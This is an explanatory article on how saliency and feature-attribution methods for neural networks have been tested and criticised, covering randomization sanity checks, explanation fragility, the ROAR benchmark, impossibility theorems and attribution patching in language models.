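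The experiment shows that a gradient-times-input map, or an integrated gradients map with a baseline of zero, can't be interpreted without knowing how the data were encoded. It is not evidence against integrated gradients with a baseline that keeps its meaning when the encoding changes. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a method is reliable, since guided backpropagation passed it but failed the parameter test.

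### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered the image. They looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the map $I$ as much as possible but leaves the predicted label alone:

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same label}$$

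Here $D$ measures the difference between two maps, and $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel may change. The search takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases $D$. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third moves importance to a region the attacker picks. In one example, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted a cloud above it.

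The researchers attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. Even random noise changed the maps. After every pixel was randomly moved up or down by 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the old and new maps shared on average fewer than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

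The explanation lies in the second derivatives. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has none, so its map cannot change. For a single nonlinear unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, each pixel's score changes by the relative amount

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed Euclidean length, this sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, which is why large images are vulnerable. In this model, however, every pixel's score changes by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only in a network with several units that respond differently to the step.

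Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility to the network rather than to a fault in the method, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. Their result does mean that a few top pixels can't be treated as stable reasons for a prediction, which is how a doctor might use them when choosing where to take a biopsy. It also means that someone can tamper with the explanation without changing the prediction.

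### Removing the top pixels and retraining

A map can respond to the weights, withstand noise and still highlight the wrong pixels. The older test that alters the top-scoring pixels cannot settle this, because the network was never trained on altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the network on such images. Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

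1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means that the removed pixels held more useful information.

They tested 18 variants of the methods on three photograph collections (ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap) and trained five networks for each condition. Two controls, a random choice of pixels and an edge detector, did not use the network.

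With 90% of pixels removed at random, a retrained ImageNet classifier was still 63.53% accurate, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Most of the drop in the older test, which skipped retraining, therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice on any dataset, and usually did worse. They did no better than the edge detector either. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad did not help. But two variants of SmoothGrad beat both controls by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps.

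The basic maps may have done poorly partly because their rankings kept the sign of each score. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the maps, without any averaging, lifted them slightly above random choice. Squaring cannot reorder scores that are all positive, so the original rankings must have included negative scores, and a pixel that counted strongly against the class would have ranked last.

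Grad-CAM was not in the original benchmark, but it did well in later experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) placed it among the best methods and integrated gradients among the poor ones, despite the axioms that integrated gradients satisfy. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had been removed. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps. Their own method matched Grad-CAM when they smoothed its maps too.

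Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, confirmed that the benchmark favours blurry maps. They first compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses a model:

| Accuracy after retraining | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

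The rectangle does more damage because it can cover a whole bird, while a scattered missing pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours. Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A map can therefore score well because of the shape of the area it highlights, and speckle may partly explain a bad score.

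The retrained network can also find new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that it can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Redundancy is a deeper problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose a bird's head and tail both identify the species, and the original network uses only the head. A perfect map marks the head, but once those pixels are removed, the retrained network learns to use the tail and its accuracy hardly falls. ROAR is good evidence against using raw gradient or integrated gradients rankings to find the pixels that hold a dataset's information, but weaker evidence that those rankings misdescribe the original network.

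### Whether people can find faults with the maps

Debugging is a more direct test, because researchers can plant a fault and know the right answer. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when no animal was present. Most attribution maps did give weight to the background.

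How well the methods succeeded depends on the reference map they are compared with. Compared with an ideal map that marks only the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the similarity measure SSIM, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best on ROAR, scored below 0.08. All methods scored at least 0.78 when the ideal map was weighted by the method's own output on the bare background. This second comparison favours every method because it partly compares the method with itself.

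The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps would have given a person little reason to suspect the labels.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The testers saw the images, the predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rejected models with mislabelled data or randomized weights, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, and some testers still recommended it. Many people can recognize a dog breed,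 so the study doesn't show whether they would rely more on maps in an unfamiliar field.

A tester who already suspects the background has an easier task than one who does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case with X-rays of hands and knees as well as dog photographs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to read the tag instead of the bones. They compared this faulty network with a sound one, again by SSIM:

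| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks, untagged image: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

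The first row shows that all four methods find the tag when the network uses it. But the third row shows that they also mark the tag, only somewhat less clearly, when the network ignores it, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that a sound network relies on the tag. In the second row, the engineer has no tagged images. Guided backpropagation then gives much the same map for both networks, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The other three methods give different maps, but an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its map with. When the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, no method revealed it reliably.

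In a study with 200 participants, those who saw SmoothGrad saliency maps also did not reject a faulty model. Its median rating was 4 out of 5 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. Only warned participants who used TCAV, a method that tests a network for a concept named in advance, rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

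*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. The practical advice of Adebayo and colleagues is still reasonable. A map can help check for a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, provided the images contain the shortcut and the map is made for the class it is tied to. Because of the false alarms, the check needs confirmation by other means, such as removing the tag and seeing whether the prediction changes. A clean-looking map does not show that a medical model is free of shortcuts.

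### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

All these results depend on particular networks and images. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on them. The limit applies to attributions that are complete and linear. The baseline for completeness can be a single input or a whole distribution of inputs. The paper uses "linear" to mean that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must receive the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

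Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete.

Users may want to infer from an attribution score how the model behaves near the actual input. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and an auditor might want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. A model with a single input $z$ shows why this is difficult. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, completeness requires the attribution score to equal $f(2) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves between those points.

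| Model $f(z)$ | $f(0)$ | $f(2)$ | Score | Effect of raising $z$ slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| $\min(2z,\ 3-z)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| $\min(z,\ 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| $\max(-z,\ z-2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | output rises |

The first three models receive the same score although each behaves differently near 2. The fourth receives a score of zero although its output is sensitive to $z$. The example extends to models with many inputs because, by linearity, adding functions of other features does not change the score of $z$.

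Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a rising model and a falling model have the same score. A user who sees only that score must answer "falling" with the same probability $c$ for both, and "rising" with probability $1-c$. The user is then right about the rising model with probability $1-c$ and about the falling model with probability $c$, which add up to 1. Tossing a suitably weighted coin without looking at the score would do equally well.

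The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must reach outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to connect any local behaviour to any value further away with straight segments. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

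The theorem shows only that the guarantee fails for some models, and trained networks may rarely resemble the second model in the table. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, for randomly drawn polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets.

The theorem rules out the common inferences that a positive score means increasing the feature will increase the output, and that a zero score means the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a study of clinical trials, which treated near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule made no difference to patient survival. The scores can still be accurate about what they measure. In every row of the table, the score is exactly the change in output when $z$ moves from 0 to 2.

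The plain gradient is enough for questions about very small changes to a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times with the feature changed. This can outperform more complex attribution methods.

Others have since proved related limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results. It argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A computer has checked its proof, so a logical error is unlikely, but the definitions may still not fit what users need.

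### Was attribution discredited?

The early critics still saw value in saliency methods. Kindermans and colleagues wrote in 2017 that these methods "remain valuable tools to gain intuition about the network". Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks on saliency maps with attacks on predictions, which nobody takes as proof that neural networks are useless. Hooker and colleagues called the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad important progress.

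Harsher judgements followed. In February 2019, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* listed the belief that saliency maps are robust as a myth, citing the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. By 2022, Adebayo and colleagues thought that finding spurious signals might require "a completely different paradigm of methods". Their judgement extended beyond attribution, because they had also tested TCAV and a method that ranks training examples by influence, and found neither effective for signals that users did not already suspect.

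Distrust seems to have been strongest among researchers who evaluate explanation methods, but people kept applying the methods. Bilodeau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that complete and linear methods were commonly considered more reliable than the gradient. They listed uses of SHAP and integrated gradients in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and prognosis, and chemistry. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of brain recordings from people with and without autism, adopted ROAR in response to the criticism to check its attribution maps, and continued to use them.

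Attribution was still widely used in 2026. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. They accept most of the criticisms but trace many of the failures to unstated assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A user who reports only one method's ranking therefore risks presenting a result that depends on the method as a fact about the model.

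Criticism also became broader as it was retold. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an inference users draw from attribution scores fails for methods that meet two requirements, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize the theorem as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

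General surveys had given the failures less attention. Sarpong and Commey compared ten earlier surveys and credited only one, from 2023, with substantial coverage of evaluation and failure. They rated the coverage in Molnar's 2022 book on interpretable machine learning as brief or partial. They made the comparison to show what their own survey adds, so the ratings are not neutral, but the ratings do suggest that the case against saliency maps had not become the standard account of the subject.

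Song and colleagues presented their critique of ROAR at a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. They called attribution methods "foundational building blocks" of that work, including the search for circuits, and said this was why the methods needed better tests.

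## Re-examinations of the randomization test

A saliency map may change little when the network is randomized, even if the method depends on the network. The comparison may discard the signs of the scores, the image may contain only one object worth highlighting, or the randomized network may still respond to the same parts of the image. A method can also pass the test only because its maps are noisy, since noisy maps change anyway. Four papers from 2021 to 2024 studied these possibilities, and three of them dispute the 2018 preference for the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

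### Signs, blank pixels and scaling

The treatment of signs alone can turn a pass into a fail. Take an image of five pixels and two linear networks, A and B, whose weights are all 1 or −1. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Score in network A | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
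| Score in network B | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The absolute scores are identical, so an absolute-value display shows the same picture for both networks, and the absolute rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the ranks from the lowest score upwards are 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 for A and 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 for B. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 20, and Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 20}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0$$

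The method fails on one measure and passes on the other. The signed result is more informative because the networks differ in whether pixels 2, 3 and 4 raise or lower the output.

Sundararajan and Taly measured how the black background of 50 MNIST digits affected the randomization test for integrated gradients. The background kept the absolute rank correlation near 1.0 as they randomized the network, while the signed correlation fell to 0.0. Without the black pixels, the absolute correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. A correlation of 0.4 doesn't show that the method failed the test, because maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random vectors had an average correlation of 0.424.

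The 2018 tests also scaled every map to a fixed range, which makes the result depend on the most extreme pixel. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a maximum is an unstable statistic. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels with scores of 1 or −1, and one score changes to 10. Dividing by the maximum then shrinks every other score tenfold. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the mean squared score, which the outlier changes by only 0.5%. Rescaling a map this way affects the similarity measure SSIM but not rank correlations.

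### Multiplying by the input, on images and on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the effect of the input image by computing integrated gradients with and without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. They randomized an Inception image classifier from the top layer down. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the maps with the factor. The factor made almost no difference to signed rank correlation, which fell close to zero after the first layer for both versions.

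The researchers then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. This time, both versions changed as soon as randomization began, with a median cosine similarity near zero. Each number in a word's embedding gets its own score, and users normally add these up to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and embeddings have no visible structure, like the outline of a bird, that could appear in the scores.

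Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization on text than on images. That conclusion depends partly on the measure, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Their rank correlations were typically near zero for both, with more spread on text. They also averaged over only ten images and ten sentences. Their advice to compare maps with and without the input factor is still sound, because the difference shows how much of a map comes from the photograph.

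*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) keeps the multiplication by the input but changes the rest of the method. Its technique, competition among labels, uses the gradients of all the class scores instead of only the chosen class's score, and sets some pixels to zero. With this change, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both passed the sanity checks.

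### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld argued that the images can cause a method to fail the randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If an untrained network responds to the digit at all, its map will highlight the digit, and so will a correct map of the trained network. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks. Many ImageNet photographs pose the same problem because they show a single centred object.

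In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld remove its influence by comparing the maps separately for each task and averaging the differences:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the untrained one. The 2018 experiments correspond to using only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, designed so that a trained network should attend to something an untrained network would not single out:

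- In the half-digit task, they deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half, and the network had to detect the deletion.
- In the added-shape task, they placed a rectangle, a circle or nothing beside a digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- In the image-pair task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and the trained network was about 77% accurate.

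On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In the image pairs, the untrained network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the one relevant to the task. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation on the basis of the sanity checks.

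This result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is wholly independent of the model. It is weaker evidence that the method is as sensitive as the gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores. Their criterion is also lenient, as they acknowledged. A method can pass by responding to the weights on one artificial task, even if it ignores them on every natural photograph. The choice of task also cannot by itself explain why the gradient's maps changed in 2018 while guided backpropagation's maps of the same photographs did not.

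### Noise and surviving activations

Binder and colleagues proposed an explanation for that difference. For each pair of patches, the SSIM formula includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the covariance cannot be negative, the factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, which is what two patches of unrelated noise produce. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get the best possible score. Binder and colleagues proved a similar result for rank correlation. Gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from noise that would make any two of its maps differ.

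They also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers, meanwhile, tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit with new random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large activation is at least $K$ times as big as any small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is no more than

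$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this probability is 3.2%. With a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, it rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues estimated the probability from the activations of three trained networks and found it to be low.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more. Their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A stable map was correct here, since the network's behaviour had changed little.

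Binder and colleagues compared the randomization ranking with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomization test.

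The occlusion result does not prove that guided backpropagation is faithful. Blurring removes edges and texture, so the test may favour any map that marks edges, and the comparison did not include an edge detector. When Hooker and colleagues included one in their retraining benchmark, guided backpropagation did not beat it. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect criterion and concluded only that similarity scores can show whether randomization affects a map but cannot rank the methods that pass.

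### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) responds to these criticisms with two new versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), the paper's name for the parameter test.

Smooth MPRT applies SmoothGrad's remedy before the comparison, averaging each map over $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i\right)$$

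The $e_i$ are maps of the trained network, the $\hat e_i$ are maps of the randomized one, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure, here SSIM. The researchers recommend 50 copies, since using more made little difference. They also randomized from the bottom layer upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that the random layers received no learned features.

Smoothing greatly raised the similarity scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed those of guided backpropagation, so the plain gradient's advantage had come partly from noise. However, noise of the kind that averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the spread between methods. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet classifier, VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, ResNet-18.

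The order of randomization had a larger effect. In either order, ImageNet accuracy fell to chance after one layer, but every method's maps changed more when the researchers randomized the network from the bottom up. Guided backpropagation's maps had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, but they did change under bottom-up randomization. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders end with a completely random network, so their results can differ only at the intermediate steps.

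Efficient MPRT avoids the intermediate steps and the similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. It then measures the relative rise in entropy after complete randomization:

$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If a map's scores are split equally between two bins before randomization and among four afterwards, their entropy doubles from $\ln 2$ to $\ln 4$, and the test result is 1. On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 result.

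The reversal calls for caution because a histogram does not record where the scores are. Moving every score to a different pixel would change the map but not its entropy, so Efficient MPRT would record no change. A map could also gain entropy while still showing the outline of the same bird. Efficient MPRT ranked purely random maps lower than the original MPRT did, as it should, but in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP below the random maps.

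Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the original test and its new versions by checking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under minor changes to the image or weights and shifted under disruptive ones. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, one new version scored higher than the original in all 16 combinations of data, network and methods. But no version scored above 0.74, and the largest improvement on ImageNet was only 0.05. The new tests are better supported than the old one, but not reliable enough to determine which attribution method is best.

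### What survives of the 2018 result

These criticisms do not fully explain why guided backpropagation's maps are stable under randomization. Lost signs are not the cause, because Hedström and colleagues kept the signs and improved the scaling, and top-down randomization still left the maps almost unchanged. Multiplication by the input is not the cause either, because guided backpropagation does not use it, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues still list the method among those that fail. Surviving activations may explain the stability in the early steps of the cascade, but not in the bone-age network, where Adebayo and colleagues randomized every weight and got virtually the same map. They cited a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, which would explain the stability as a property of the method itself.

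The re-examinations change the verdicts as follows:

| Method | 2018 verdict | Verdict after the re-examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Pass, but noise inflated its score |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass, with no established advantage over other methods |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed | Pass when the comparison keeps the signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Depends on the weights to some degree, but weakly on those of the upper layers |

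Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing the weights changed the explanations from every method they tested to some extent, so all of them pass if passing only requires that the weights have some effect. This rules out the strong claim that some methods are independent of the model. It also means that the 2018 results don't reliably rank the methods.

Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all accept the test's underlying requirement that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights. The warning about guided backpropagation also holds for ordinary photographs. Its map can look much the same whether the upper layers are trained or random, so anyone who wants to know what those layers have learned needs another method.

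## Attribution patching, a gradient estimate of an intervention

A researcher can find out what one attention head contributes to an answer by changing the head's output, letting the rest of the model run, and seeing how the answer changes. Activation patching is a controlled version of this experiment that replaces one internal activation with its value from another run of the same model and measures the change in output. Each replacement needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of all the replacements at once.

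### Activation patching: John and Mary

The standard example is indirect-object identification (IOI). GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and predicts "Mary". This is the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, and the model predicts "John". Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, measured the answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experiment has three steps:

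1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with the stored clean value.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an ordinary corrupted run.

If the patch moves the answer from "John" towards "Mary", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, only patches at the position of the changed name had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. This shows where the information travels, but not what the model computes from it. Nanda noted that different ways of solving the task could produce the same pattern.

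The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts call for a name, so any part of the model that only predicts that a name comes next behaves the same way in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names equally, but not a preference for one name. "John" is the more common word, and a fixed bias in the model favours it by about 1 logit, a third of the total difference. Nanda removed this bias by also running each pair with the prompts' roles swapped. In *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise trying a range of corrupted prompts, because each gives different information.

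The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the name, restoring one restores the answer, but corrupting one doesn't change it, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

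### The gradient estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt as a function of one activation $a$, with later layers recomputed whenever $a$ changes. The true effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

Attribution patching replaces $M$ with its linear approximation at the corrupted activation:

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{corr}}}$$

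When the activation is a vector, the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the gradient for every component. After these three passes, each component's score needs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

Nanda estimated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads (48 layers of 25). On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head separately at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the backward pass needs about as much compute as two more forward passes. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes, so the speed-up is $120{,}000 / 4 = 30{,}000$. Nanda conceded that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head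 at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then examine only the heads that matter. Neurons are far more numerous than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

The formula closely resembles gradient times input, with the corrupted activation replacing zero as the baseline. It also equals integrated gradients with a single gradient, taken at the baseline, instead of an average along the path, so it has the same weakness under saturation as gradient times input. A component whose activation is the same in both runs always scores zero, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. This is useful here because the researcher chose the two prompts to differ only in what is being studied.

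The main advance over saliency maps is that an attribution-patching score predicts the result of an experiment a researcher can run. Saliency maps were hard to check because nobody knew which pixels a classifier really used. A score of 0.5 for a head predicts that patching it will raise the logit difference by 0.5, and one forward pass shows whether it does. Patching also uses more realistic values than setting pixels to zero, because a patched activation comes from a real prompt. However, the model may never have combined that activation with the rest of the corrupted run.

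Researchers can check the estimate against activation patching, so they can measure its errors, find where they occur and correct them. Agreement between the two shows that the gradient correctly predicts the intervention's effect, but the intervention or the pair of prompts may still be the wrong choice for the question.

### Where the estimate is accurate

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside them, but badly for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer.

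A linear approximation works best for small changes. In a transformer, a change's size relative to the whole residual stream matters, because the model rescales the stream before each layer. One head contributes a small part of the stream, whereas a residual-stream patch replaces all of it at that position. Nanda suspected that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small acts largely as an extension of the word embeddings. If so, patching that layer's output is much like swapping one word's embedding for another's, and there is no reason to expect the model's behaviour to vary linearly between the two.

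Later measurements confirmed that attribution patching is more accurate for attention heads than for the residual stream. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found a median relative error of 5.1% for heads and 42.1% for the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, and 4.1% and 45.4% in Pythia-410M. They also tested smaller components in two layers of GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many learned features. Across about 2,500 features per layer, the estimated and measured effects were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.9996).

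Nanda recommended attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. A researcher can rank all the components by their estimates and then patch the highest-ranked ones. Underestimating a component's importance is the more serious error, because that component may never be examined, whereas overestimating it only adds a forward pass.

### Important components that the estimate misses

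Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such false negatives. They copied corrupted activations into the clean run, the opposite direction from Nanda, so they took the gradient on the clean run. They identified two common causes of false negatives.

The first is saturation in attention. A head compares a query from one position with a key from each position it can read, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score. Suppose that score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998 and a slope of 0.0025. A patch that lowers the score to 0 reduces the weight to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The gradient estimate is $-6 \times 0.0025 = -0.015$, about 34 times too small.

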